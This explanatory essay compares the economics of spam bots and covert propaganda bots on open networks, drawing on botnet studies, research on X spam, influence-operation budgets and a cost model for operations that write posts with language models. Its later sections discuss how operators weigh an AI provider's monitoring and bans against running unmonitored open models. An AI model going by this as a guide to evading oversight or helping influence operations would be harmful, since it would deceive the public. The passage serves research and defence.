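# Why propaganda bots are harder to stop than spam bots: the economics of influence operations on open networks

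## Spam bots, propaganda bots and open networks

A bot is a program that runs an account or sends messages automatically. Many bots are harmless and open about being bots, such as accounts that post train delays or earthquake readings. A spam bot is an automated account or program that sends unwanted messages in bulk to make money, for example by advertising counterfeit pills or steering people to a fake investment site. A propaganda bot is a fully or partly automated account used in an influence operation, which is an organised effort to shape opinion or debate while hiding who is behind it. The person or organisation that runs either kind of bot is the operator.

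An influence operation hides who is behind it. A foreign ministry that praises its own government under its own name is producing propaganda, but it becomes an influence operation only when the ministry pays for a few hundred invented citizens to repeat the praise. States do both at once. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, from Georgetown University's McCourt School, describes how covert accounts boost posts from openly state-run media.

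Propaganda posts need not be false. *Securing Federated Platforms* (Roth and Lai, 2024) describes "Crystal Johnson", a 2016 Twitter persona who claimed to be an African-American woman. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran the account. Most of the account's posts were true, so a moderator who looked only for lies would have left it alone.

### Automated and coordinated

Coordinated accounts act together under common direction while appearing independent. Automation describes how one account posts, whereas coordination describes how several accounts relate to one another. A lone bot that posts earthquake alerts is automated but not coordinated. If twenty office employees each post by hand as five invented people, they run a coordinated network of a hundred accounts without any automation.

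*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) compared how closely Twitter accounts acted together with how automated they looked, as scored by a tool called Botometer. The two measures were almost completely uncorrelated, though one community had higher automation scores throughout. Coordination was also weak evidence of deceit. In one group, Twitter had suspended fewer of the more tightly coordinated accounts, and the researchers thought the group might be a genuine grassroots campaign.

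Bot scores also call for some caution. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) notes that some people post in a very bot-like way and some bots pass for people. It therefore counts an account as human only if it scores below 0.2 on Botometer's scale of 0 to 1, and as a bot only if it scores above 0.6, leaving accounts from 0.2 to 0.6 undecided.

Many operations mix software with paid people. *It is not all automated and false* (Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues, 2026) defines a "troll" as a person hired to spread false information and a "cyborg" as an account run jointly by a person and a program. The study found few of either among 1,388 pro-regime accounts whose Persian-language tweets gained more than 1,000 likes in a day during the first two months of Iran's 2022 protests. It judged 84% of the accounts probably not coordinated, and most belonged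 to real supporters. However, the sample contains only accounts whose own posts became popular, so it would miss fake accounts that only liked and shared those posts. DiResta describes fake likes and shares as a standard way to make a position look more popular than it is.

### How the two kinds of bot differ

Spam bots and propaganda bots can run on the same software and use the same stolen profile photos. Their economics differ on five points.

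| | Spam bot | Propaganda bot |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The operator, who expects to earn the money back from recipients | A sponsor, such as a state or a party, out of a budget |
| What counts as success | A payment | A change in what people see, believe or bother to discuss |
| Messages needed | Very many, since few recipients ever pay | Sometimes a handful, if the right people see them |
| Urgency | High | Usually low, except near an election or in a crisis |
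| Do recipients object? | Nearly all do | Opponents may; people who agree do not |

The sponsor is often a government. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists Russia, Iran and China as the three leading sources of foreign influence operations. Some operators are commercial contractors who, like spammers, want a profit, but their clients pay them whether or not the audience spends any money.

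A spammer can count sales and compare them with the marginal cost of sending another message. Nobody can make that comparison for propaganda with much confidence, and propagandists' aims vary. Goldstein points out that a state sometimes wants people to drop a topic, and that having its tactics exposed can also help it, because exposure lowers trust in everything else people read.

Message volume is the most useful contrast between spam bots and propaganda bots, but also the least clear-cut. Propagandists want real people to see their messages, and how many do depends on who passes the messages on. DiResta gives the example of Russian state-linked media that supported a story by embedding tweets from supposed journalists whom Russian troll factories had invented. One tweet is enough for that. But Roth and Lai also describe crude political campaigns, common on Twitter from 2015 onward, that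 posted so much that they drowned out opposing voices. These campaigns look a lot like spam, and a defence against bulk posting should hurt them in much the same way.

A new spam bot has no followers, so it has to advertise where readers already are, usually in replies to other people's posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10.7 million labels that moderators and their software attached to posts on Bluesky, a Twitter-style network, during 2025. Of the posts labeled as spam, 99% were replies.

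Spam draws attention quickly, so a spam account has to earn its money before a moderator removes it. In its transparency report, Bluesky (2026) says its software placed temporary holds on about 370,000 accounts during bulk attacks in 2025. A propaganda account, by contrast, can spend six months talking about football and collecting followers before it posts anything its sponsor cares about.

It matters whether recipients object, because spam filters learn from complaints. When somebody presses "report spam", the mail provider gains a labelled example, and its software looks for the same links, wording or sending server in other messages. Almost everybody dislikes spam, so a small number of reports can expose a campaign of millions of messages.

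Propaganda gives a filter much less to learn from than spam does. People who agree with a post have no reason to report it, and people who disagree will report sincere opponents along with fake ones. Bluesky says that contentious posts attract many reports from users who just hold different views, and that some groups organise mass reporting to silence people. A filter trained on those reports would mostly learn which opinions are unpopular.

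Bluesky's figures loosely fit this picture. Users filed 2.49 million reports of spam in 2025 and about 63,000 of bot accounts. The company removed 3,619 accounts over suspected influence operations, most of which it linked to foreign state-aligned actors. It found them through staff investigations and purpose-built software, which look mainly at how accounts behave and connect. The network has far more spam than propaganda, so the gap in numbers is weak evidence of readers' sympathies. Some readers must also have failed to report fake accounts because they mistook them for real people.

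### Four open networks

On X or Facebook, one company issues every account, stores every post and can delete any post for everyone. An open network is one that anyone can join, or run a server on, without a central owner's permission. Different parties hold these three powers on an open network, and the split varies from one network to another.

**Email** is the oldest of the four. Anyone can register a domain name, the part of an address after the @ sign, for a few dollars a year and create as many addresses under it as they like. The sender's server passes each message to the recipient's server, which stores it. The recipient's provider can refuse the message, file it as junk or delete it, but only for its own customers, so nobody can withdraw a message from every mailbox that received it.

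**Mastodon** is free software for short public posts. Anyone can install it on a server, and the servers exchange posts through ActivityPub, a public standard that other programs also use. Mastodon's directory listed about 8,700 servers in May 2025, according to *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (2025). Whoever runs a server issues its accounts, and the server's name forms part of each username, as in an email address. The server stores its users' posts and sends copies to their followers' servers. Its moderators can delete posts by local users, but, as Roth and Lai explain, they can remove only the local copy of a post from another server, which affects only what their own users see. An administrator can also block another server, which cuts off everyone on it. No authority can ban an account or a server from the whole network.

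**Bluesky** divides the work further. It is built on the AT Protocol, an open set of rules for storing and exchanging posts. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Each account has a permanent identifier, and a public directory records its server and cryptographic key. The directory cannot forge an entry, because every change needs a signature from the account's previous key, but it could withhold an entry. Bluesky ran the directory itself, then announced in *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* (2025) that an independent Swiss association would take over. By April 2026, only one of the association's five board members came from Bluesky, according to session notes in FediForum's *AT Protocol* (2026).

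A personal data server stores a user's posts, and anyone may run one. A relay gathers new posts from all the data servers into a single public stream. An App View turns the stream into the threads and timelines people read. Labelers, which are separate moderation services, attach tags such as "spam" that apps use to hide or flag a post.

*AT Moderation Architecture*, by Bluesky protocol engineer Bryan Newbold, describes what each of these parties can remove. A data server can suspend an account or delete an image, but it has no tool for taking down a single post. A relay can stop forwarding an account or refuse a whole data server. An App View can hide a post or an account from everyone who reads through it. By design, no single party controls the network, but Bluesky runs the main relay, the main App View and the default labeler, so most users no longer see anything it removes. Anyone who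 objects can build a rival service from the same public stream, if they can afford it.

**Nostr** goes furthest. In *nostr*, the network's founding description, fiatjaf explains that a user writes a post, signs it with a private key and sends it to several relays, which are servers that anyone can run. (Nostr users' apps fetch posts straight from the relays, whereas a Bluesky relay supplies App Views and other services.) The user's own device generates the key that serves as their identity, at no cost, and can generate a thousand more. A relay operator can delete a post from that relay or block the key, but the user can move to a different relay. Authors can ask for their own posts to be deleted, but Nostr's specification for deletion requests doesn't guarantee that every copy will disappear.

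All four networks are exposed to the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many by creating many identities. On the first three, an attacker can set up a server and issue accounts instead of asking a provider for them. On Nostr, an attacker can create identities without a server.

### The claim about prices

A network with no central owner to ban anyone can still try to make sending messages harder or more expensive. Proof-of-work does this directly by requiring the sender to attach the solution to a puzzle that takes computing time to solve but almost none to check, so any server can verify the work without knowing who the sender is. Rate limits do so indirectly, by capping how many actions an account, address or server may take in a given time, so a sender who wants more volume has to obtain more accounts. Some Nostr relays have also begun to charge small fees to keep out fake accounts,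 according to *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2025).

The claim to be tested is that defences of this kind stop senders who need profit and volume, but not senders who need neither. As an invented example, suppose a spammer earns $100 from a million messages, and a network then adds a cost of a tenth of a cent per message. The spammer would have to pay $1,000 to earn $100, and so would have to stop. A propaganda operator who posts 500 messages a day would pay 50 cents a day.

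The claim that a price per message would stop spammers but not influence operations could be wrong on either count. The less a spammer earns per message, the more a price hurts, but spammers might avoid it, for instance by solving the puzzles on hijacked computers, or the price needed to stop them might be too high for ordinary users. Influence operations might also need more messages than the story of the single well-placed tweet suggests, in which case a price would hurt them too.

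## How spam makes money, and why raising its costs hurts it

A spammer who sells pills pays something for every email and earns money only when a recipient buys. Whether the campaign is worth continuing depends on the response rate r (the share of messages that lead to a sale), the profit m on each sale, and the cost c of sending one more message. The campaign makes money as long as

r × m > c

Suppose one message in a million leads to a sale and each sale brings in $50. If a million messages cost less than $50 to send, every extra message adds to the profit and the spammer does best by sending as many as possible, but above $50 every extra message loses money.

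*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) sets out this rule and compares spam with paper advertising. A mail-order firm paid at least $250 to reach a thousand people, and about 2.15% responded, so each response cost about $12. Email costs so little to send that a campaign can be profitable with a far lower response rate.

Spammers also have fixed costs, such as web addresses and programmers' pay. If these total F, a spammer has to send more than F / (r × m − c) messages to make a profit. In an invented example, a spammer with fixed costs of $1,000 earns $4 per million messages and spends $1 per million to send them, so breaks even at about 333 million messages. If the sending cost rises to $3 per million, the break-even point rises to a billion messages, and at $4 the spammer can't break even at any volume. A price per message therefore raises the volume a spammer needs, while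 a rate limit makes that volume harder to reach.

### 350 million emails, 28 sales

In 2008 there was almost no public evidence about r. Kanich and colleagues measured it by infiltrating Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's operators used some infected machines as relays to pass message templates and address lists to "worker" machines, which sent the email. The researchers ran eight relays and altered the instructions passing through them so that the links in some of the spam led to a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website.

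The copy looked like the real shop until a visitor clicked the checkout button and got an error message. The researchers counted each click as a sale. They took no money or card details, and they sent no spam of their own, since Storm's workers would have sent the same emails through other relays. The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
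|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.0000081% |

Mail servers rejected about three quarters of the emails, and spam filters then caught most of the rest at the big webmail providers. In the researchers' own test accounts, Gmail let about one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox and Hotmail let in none. It took about 12.4 million emails to produce one sale.

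The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or just under $100 each. Online pharmacies of this kind typically paid the spammer a commission of 40 to 50%. At 50%, a million emails earned the spammer about $3.93. The retail price of sending a million spam emails was just under $80, so anyone who hired a botnet for this campaign would have spent about twenty times what they earned. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam for their own profit, in which case their main expense would have been paying two or three good programmers.

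Storm's owners made up for the tiny earnings per email by sending billions of them. The researchers' relays handled roughly 1.5% of the botnet, which implies about 23 billion pharmacy emails in those 26 days. The same scaling puts the campaign's revenue at about $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million over a year of continuous sending, with perhaps half going to the spammer.

An added cost of a thousandth of a cent per email would have made the spam unprofitable. That is $10 per million emails, more than double what the spammer earned from them. Kanich and colleagues concluded that spammers may be "economically susceptible to new defenses".

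They also warned against using their response rate to justify assumptions elsewhere. It comes from only 28 sales by one botnet, and other rates can be very different. They cite a 2003 *Wall Street Journal* report on a spammer who sold a herbal stimulant to 0.036% of ten million recipients, about 4,500 times Storm's rate. Even at a profit of $10 a sale, he would have earned $3,600 per million emails, so a price that ruined Storm's pill business would barely have affected him. Fraud could also survive such a price. A scammer who takes $5,000 from one victim in every ten million messages earns $500 per million. A price per message removes the least profitable spam first, and the most harmful kinds may well be among the last to go.

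Spammers can also try to shift their costs to other people. *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT course notes, lists botnets, hijacked webmail accounts and hijacked blocks of internet addresses as ways around sending restrictions. According to the notes, none of these is free, and spam was cheaper to send before mail servers began refusing mail from known spamming addresses.

Of the 40,864 Storm workers that reported deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blocklist of spamming machines. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any spamming orders, and half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. A blocklisted address is worth much less to a spammer because many mail servers refuse everything it sends. Storm therefore also sent spam whose only purpose was to infect more computers. Kanich and colleagues estimated that these campaigns could add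 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day.

### Collecting the payment

Even a spammer who can send messages for free has to get paid. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced how money moved through the whole spam business in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software.

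One order shows how many parties a sale involved. On 27 October a botnet called Grum delivered an email advertising Viagra. The email linked to a web address registered with a Russian company. A server in China directed that address to a machine in Brazil, which displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express. The shop was run by a Russian affiliate programme, a business that supplies the shop, the payment handling and the goods, and pays spammers a commission for bringing in customers. The checkout page came from Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the card payment, and the pills arrived from Chennai in India ten days later.

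Most of these parties were easy to replace. A web address cost under a dollar in bulk, and thousands of firms rented out servers. Criminals who preferred infected computers could buy a thousand in Asia for $5 to $10. If a defender shut any of these down, the spammer could replace it quickly and cheaply.

Banks were much harder to replace. Three of them handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, weighted by how much spam advertised each seller. This assumes each affiliate programme used the same bank for all its sites, which the test orders confirmed with two exceptions. Few banks would knowingly take such business, and opening a merchant account took days or weeks; the quickest provider the researchers found needed five days. During four more months of test orders, many programmes changed banks, but nearly always to one the study had already identified, and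 only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could identify a seller's new bank with a few test purchases, in less time than the seller needed to open an account there. The researchers acknowledged that the proposal would face political obstacles, but American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in much the same way.

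Blocking payments is of little use against propaganda bots, because their money comes from a sponsor and not from their readers.

### A small income and a large bill

Spam does far more damage than spammers earn from it. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertise took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, even though the harm is counted only in the United States. The revenue estimate is rough. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, puts the spammers' benefits at around $300 million, which would still make the ratio more than sixty to one.

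Spammers bear almost none of this harm, so it gives them no reason to stop. But their small income makes them vulnerable to higher costs. Adding $200 million a year to their costs worldwide, about a hundredth of what spam was costing Americans, would cancel out their entire revenue.

By 2012 there were signs that email spam had begun to fall. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) reports that spam had made up 80 to 90% of all email in the preceding years, and raises the question of whether spammers were giving up or moving elsewhere. Many have certainly moved to social networks.

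### Chinese-language spam on X

X is a closed network, but it offers the best recent evidence of how spam bots and political accounts fare side by side. For *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024), DFRLab, which studies online manipulation, searched X for place names in Chinese. The results were full of advertisements for sports betting and sexual services, and the betting links led to what appeared to be working gambling sites. No account advertised both, which suggests that several separate businesses were involved.

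Similar spam had buried posts about the protests against China's zero-COVID policy in late 2022. Many observers suspected the Chinese government was behind it, but DFRLab thinks the advertisers were just advertising and hid the protest posts by accident. If so, ordinary spam had the effect of an influence operation without any political sponsor.

Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of spam on a much larger scale in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*. They started with every post from May 2024 to March 2026 that X's software had labelled as Japanese. They then looked for accounts that wrote almost entirely in Chinese, which they identified by the near absence of kana, the phonetic characters that Japanese mixes with Chinese ones. Just over a million such accounts had posted at least thirteen times.

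The researchers then looked for repeated text, first stripping out the emoji, links, usernames and spaces that spammers vary to make identical messages look different. The most common wording, roughly "an opportunity to make money", appeared in 65.6 million posts, of which only 2,327 matched exactly before this step. The researchers counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

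This procedure picked out 734,173 accounts, which together had posted about 495 million times. Many of them had been created within seconds of each other. The median account's first and last posts were about 1.8 days apart, compared with about ten months for other Chinese-language accounts.

Only 0.038% of the posts made political claims. About 30% carried no recognisable message, 24% concerned everyday topics such as food and weather, 23% offered ways to make money and 18% were praise or good wishes. These shares come from a language model that classified the most common wordings, which made up 98% of all the posts, and a sample of the rest. The model's labels agreed only moderately with those of two human coders, but using the human labels would have given a political share of 0.035%.

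How meaningless posts make money is unclear, but the money may have come from X itself. X shares revenue with some users, and on 8 November 2024 it changed the formula so that payouts depended on likes, replies and reposts from paying subscribers instead of on advertisements shown among the replies. Five days later, posting by the coordinated accounts jumped. More than half of their mentions were of other coordinated accounts, as one would expect if they were inflating each other's engagement.

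The coordinated accounts' posts suggest that they were after payouts rather than trying to bury news of an attack in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, where a driver killed 35 people on 11 November. A government trying to bury that news might have flooded X with irrelevant posts containing the same search terms, but only 3 of the accounts' 207,534 text posts during the surge contained words for the attack. Words about the payout scheme appeared in 2.4% of the posts, seven times the rate among other Chinese-language accounts.

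Ichikawa and colleagues rightly call the link to payouts tentative. Posting by ordinary Chinese-language accounts also rose about sevenfold that day, so X may have changed which posts it labelled as Japanese. A second, larger surge began in May 2025, when daily posts by coordinated accounts rose from 85,000 to 953,000 overnight, and the researchers found no change in X's rules to explain it. But if payouts do drive some of this spam, X can cut off the income by changing whom it pays, which puts it in a similar position to the three banks in 2010.

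When the researchers checked the accounts, X had suspended 96.79% of them, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. But the accounts had still produced the 495 million posts, an average of about 670 each. DFRLab found accounts on sale for under fifty cents, so a suspension would add less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each post. That increase would have made Storm's pharmacy campaign unprofitable, but whoever ran these accounts evidently tolerated it.

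One result is evidence against the idea that propaganda bots are harder to stop than commercial ones. X had suspended all the accounts that posted mainly political claims, compared with 91.2% of those that posted mainly what the model classed as illegal material.

The result deserves limited weight. Ichikawa and colleagues do not report how many accounts were mainly political, and the number may be small because there were so few political posts. X does not publish its reasons for suspending individual accounts, so it may have removed these for repetitive posting rather than for their politics. X can also remove an account for all its users, which nobody can do across the whole of email, Mastodon or Nostr.

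The method also catches only operators who post the same text repeatedly. The study does not cover campaigns in Japanese or accounts that vary their wording, which language models now make easy to do. The 100% figure is good evidence that propaganda bots will be stopped if they behave like spam bots, but an operator who gives each account its own writing style and posts twice a day would not have appeared in the sample.

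## Who pays for influence operations, and what a post costs them

An influence operation has no sales, so the spammer's break-even rule doesn't apply to it. The operator receives a sum of money and spends it. With a budget B and a cost of c per post, that buys B / c posts. If a network adds a charge p to each post, the same budget buys B / (c + p), so the charge removes this share of the posts:

p / (c + p)

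Suppose an operator has $10,000 and pays writers 50 cents a post, enough for 20,000 posts. A charge of a tenth of a cent per post would reduce that to about 19,960, a loss of 0.2%. Halving the operator's output would take a charge of 50 cents per post, and few ordinary users would post anything at that price. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per post, which would have made Storm's pharmacy spam unprofitable, would cost this operator less in total than the price of one post.

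The operator also has no break-even point beyond which it has to give up, so it just posts a little less. How much less depends on c, and most of what we know about c comes from court cases, journalists, interviews with paid operatives and, more recently, AI companies' reports on customers they have banned.

### Budgets on record

The best-documented operation is the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the Crystal Johnson account. In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted it along with two other companies and thirteen people. The Justice Department alleged that it employed hundreds of people, from inventors of fake personas to technicians, on an annual budget of millions of dollars. The Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin allegedly funded it through his catering and consulting companies.

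Later that year prosecutors charged Elena Khusyaynova, accusing her of managing the finances of Project Lakhta, the wider programme that included the Agency. The Justice Department said the project's proposed budgets from January 2016 to June 2018 totalled more than $35 million, only part of it for work aimed at the United States. The expenses included activists, social media advertisements, domain names and proxy servers, which hide where a user is connecting from. The Daily Beast put the 2016 and 2017 budgets at about $12 million each, consistent with a report by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2018) of about 500 staff and $1 million a month. Actual spending may have differed from the proposed budgets in the complaint.

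A charge per post would have made little difference to sums like these. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how many tweets state-linked operations had posted from the sizes of the data files that Twitter released after removing them. The estimates were about 5 million for Russia, 15 million for Turkey, and 17 million each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia. At a tenth of a cent per tweet, the Russian tweets would have cost $5,000. Musser thinks the released data greatly understate the real activity, but even a hundred times as many tweets would have cost only $500,000, about 4% of one year of Project Lakhta's budget.

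Some governments hire firms instead. Musser cites research that found at least $60 million in public contracts between states and private influence firms from January 2019 to November 2020. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, asked ChatGPT to translate a price list while preparing to offer unnamed clients campaigns in Africa. The services included running accounts on X and Telegram, a bilingual news website, paid articles in the French-language press and a network of accounts to amplify them. One proposal for interfering in an election also involved local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that any of this had happened, so $600,000 is what Rybar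 hoped to charge, and the money may never have been spent.

Musser cites an estimate that China's government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly written by salaried officials. A charge of a tenth of a cent per comment would come to $448,000 a year, spread over many government offices. Most of those comments are on Chinese sites, which would have no reason to charge for them, but similar work is done on foreign platforms. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose draft reports described 300 operators in a single province working on Chinese and foreign platforms, with equivalent teams elsewhere.

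### Paying for volume

Venezuela has gone furthest in paying people by the post. In *Strategies and Vulnerabilities of Participants in Venezuelan Influence Operations*, Recabarren, Carbunar and colleagues interviewed 19 people who promoted political content on Twitter, 14 of whom supported the government. They found the interviewees through Telegram groups where operatives receive instructions, then checked some of the interviewees' claims against four months of their posts.

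Several government supporters described a state platform called Patria, where people register their Twitter accounts and record their activity. An account that posts around 50 tweets and at least 300 retweets a day earns an activity award, and posts that get a lot of engagement from other participants earn a further bonus. Some people also said they received money or food from individual politicians, in one case a monthly bag of groceries. Two others had little choice because they were on the government payroll and posted political content as part of their jobs. According to the researchers, state employees who don't tweet in the government's favour may lose pay or food stamps.

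Patria pays for activity, and some of its bonuses reward operatives for responding to each other. A supervisor looking at the totals would see thousands of retweets without knowing whether anyone outside the operation had read the posts. Sponsors of influence operations generally face the same difficulty. Musser notes that propagandists inside a government also face less pressure to cut costs than a commercial firm does. Staff who depend on their sponsor for money therefore have good reason to report large numbers and present any reaction as a success, and the sponsor has little to check their reports against.

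It is hard to tell how much operators exaggerate, partly because their own reports are often the main evidence of what they did. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to unnamed superiors. They claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that one had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI looked into the claimed campaigns and found that those that placed stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts. So the reports weren't entirely made up, although the operators had reason to emphasize their successes.

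In one of the Chinese reports that OpenAI described in February 2026, a unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. According to another, platforms had taken down almost 200 of an operation's accounts within its first few days. The same user also claimed in the reports that harassment had driven some dissidents to post less or stop altogether. OpenAI could not confirm this, and three of the targets it checked still had active accounts on X.

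Influence operations can keep their funding despite poor results or exposure, whereas a spammer would presumably give up a campaign that had earned nothing for a year. According to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, Khusyaynova billed one of Prigozhin's companies for about $250,000 on the day in February 2018 that American prosecutors announced charges against her colleagues. OpenAI reports in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) that it banned a Russian operation it had exposed a year earlier. A marketing company appeared to be running it.

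### What a hired writer costs

Musser calculated the cost of a post from the wages Russian operations paid their writers and the number of posts they expected. Job advertisements for the Internet Research Agency in 2014 and 2015 offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. In 2022 a reporter from the St Petersburg outlet *Fontanka* interviewed for a job at Cyber Front Z, which seems to have links to the Agency, and was offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or about 20 to 25 an hour. The Agency's earlier Twitter staff had to write only five or six tweets an hour.

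The cost of a post is the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts they write in an hour. Musser treated any wage from $1.41 to $9.53 and any speed from 5 to 25 posts an hour as equally likely. The resulting cost ranges from 6 cents to $1.91 a post, with an average of 44 cents.

The average combines two kinds of work that cost very different amounts. Judging by wages and quotas, a quick comment cost Cyber Front Z about 6 to 14 cents, while a tweet cost the Agency roughly 46 cents to $1.91. China's "50 cent army" of paid commenters is named for a payment of half a yuan per post, about seven US cents, which suggests that Chinese comments cost less. Musser notes that 44 cents is close to the 50 cents in the name, but the match is a coincidence because the currencies differ.

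These figures cover only writing. Operators also have to obtain accounts, keep them from being suspended and find an audience, and Musser accepts that this may cost more than the writing. Including these costs would raise c, so a small charge per post would matter even less.

### When a language model is cheaper

Having a model write posts that nobody checks is far cheaper than paying a person to write them. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.00006 per token (a word or part of a word) for GPT-4, then its strongest model, so a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. Musser allowed for a range of 0.06 to 2.4 cents a post, because an operator running a model on its own computers might pay more.

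Most operators would want somebody to read the posts first, and then the comparison is less obvious. Suppose a reviewer gets through drafts α times as fast as a writer produces posts, the model costs IC per draft, and a share p of the drafts are usable. (Musser's p has nothing to do with the charge p above, so the usable share is u from here on.) A reviewed post is cheaper than a written one when

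(w / (αL) + IC) / u < w / L

In an invented example, a writer is paid $5 an hour and writes ten posts in that time, so each post costs 50 cents. A reviewer on the same wage checks 60 model-written drafts an hour, so each draft costs about 8.3 cents to review, plus one cent to generate. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 19 cents. If only one in six is usable, the cost rises to 56 cents, and hiring writers is cheaper. The two methods cost the same when about 19% of the drafts are usable.

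Musser didn't know α for propaganda, so he borrowed a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers using AI assistants. Across 10,000 random combinations of the unknowns, the model became worthwhile on average when 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. GPT-3, which is older and much weaker than GPT-4, probably met that threshold. In an earlier persuasion experiment it wrote 18 propaganda articles, and the researchers rejected only two as off the point.

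If 75% of drafts are usable, an operator posting ten million times saves about $3 million compared with hiring writers. The estimated savings range from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mostly because wages and writing speeds are uncertain. A reviewed post costs about 13 cents, averaged over Musser's assumptions.

Prices have changed since 2023, but lower model prices save little for an operator who keeps the reviewer. Even if the model were free, the average cost would fall only from 13 cents to about 12, because nearly all the money goes to the person reading the drafts. Better models save more because the reviewer discards fewer drafts. If every draft were usable and the reviewer worked ten times as fast as a writer, the average cost would be between four and five cents, and an operator could get below that only by dropping the reviewer.

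Musser's lowest price for unreviewed posts is probably too high for 2026. A short political comment doesn't require a very strong model, and in 2023 OpenAI's smaller GPT-3.5 already cost a thirtieth as much per token as GPT-4. That was less than a hundredth of a cent per post.

### Why monitoring adds little to the bill

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor what customers ask for and ban propagandists. Musser assumes that after a ban, one worker spends between half an hour and two hours setting up a new account, which costs the operator $6.84 on average. This adds less than a cent to the cost of each draft if the company catches one draft in a thousand, and about seven cents if it catches one in a hundred. If 75% of a model's drafts are usable, the company would have to catch about 4% of drafts (95% range: 0.9% to 12%) before hiring writers became cheaper.

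That calculation assumes that the operator's only alternative is to hire writers. But an operator can also download an open model and run it privately, where nobody can monitor it. Let u₁ be the share of usable drafts from the monitored model and u₂ the share from the open one. If λ is the chance that the company catches a given draft and P is the cost of a ban, the monitored model is worth using only while

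Pλ < (w / (αL) + IC) × (u₁ − u₂) / u₂

The cost that monitoring can add to a campaign falls toward zero as open models approach the quality of monitored ones. If the open model does 90% as well as the monitored one, and both produce usable posts more than half the time, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, or less than 2.5 cents a post. A similar comparison elsewhere in the paper gives $740,000, with a range of $44,000 to $3 million, so both figures are uncertain.

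Musser also estimated that adapting an open model to the work is worthwhile for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts, if the adaptation costs $600 and makes the model as good as a monitored one on which one draft in a thousand is caught. Training a model from scratch, at an assumed $4.6 million, becomes worthwhile only above about 410 million posts.

In one of the cases from February 2026, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports described teams trying out DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open models, on their own machines, although OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

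Some operators don't switch so readily. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers accounts that were probably run by a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. They hid their location with software and used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher American electricity bills. Capable Chinese models were freely available to them, and OpenAI doesn't know why they chose an American one. Musser had suggested that propagandists might prefer a convenient tool to the cheapest one, citing networks of Twitter accounts that had carelessly posted ChatGPT's refusal messages.

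Monitoring can set an operator back by much more than a couple of hours' work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) explains how an investigation of AI-written social media posts led the company to a fake research institute with an address in Israel. The institute, which called itself the International Burke Institute, had been building its website since early 2025. Its own articles didn't come from ChatGPT, so OpenAI might never have noticed the institute if the operators had written a few promotional posts by hand.

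### What operators do with the models

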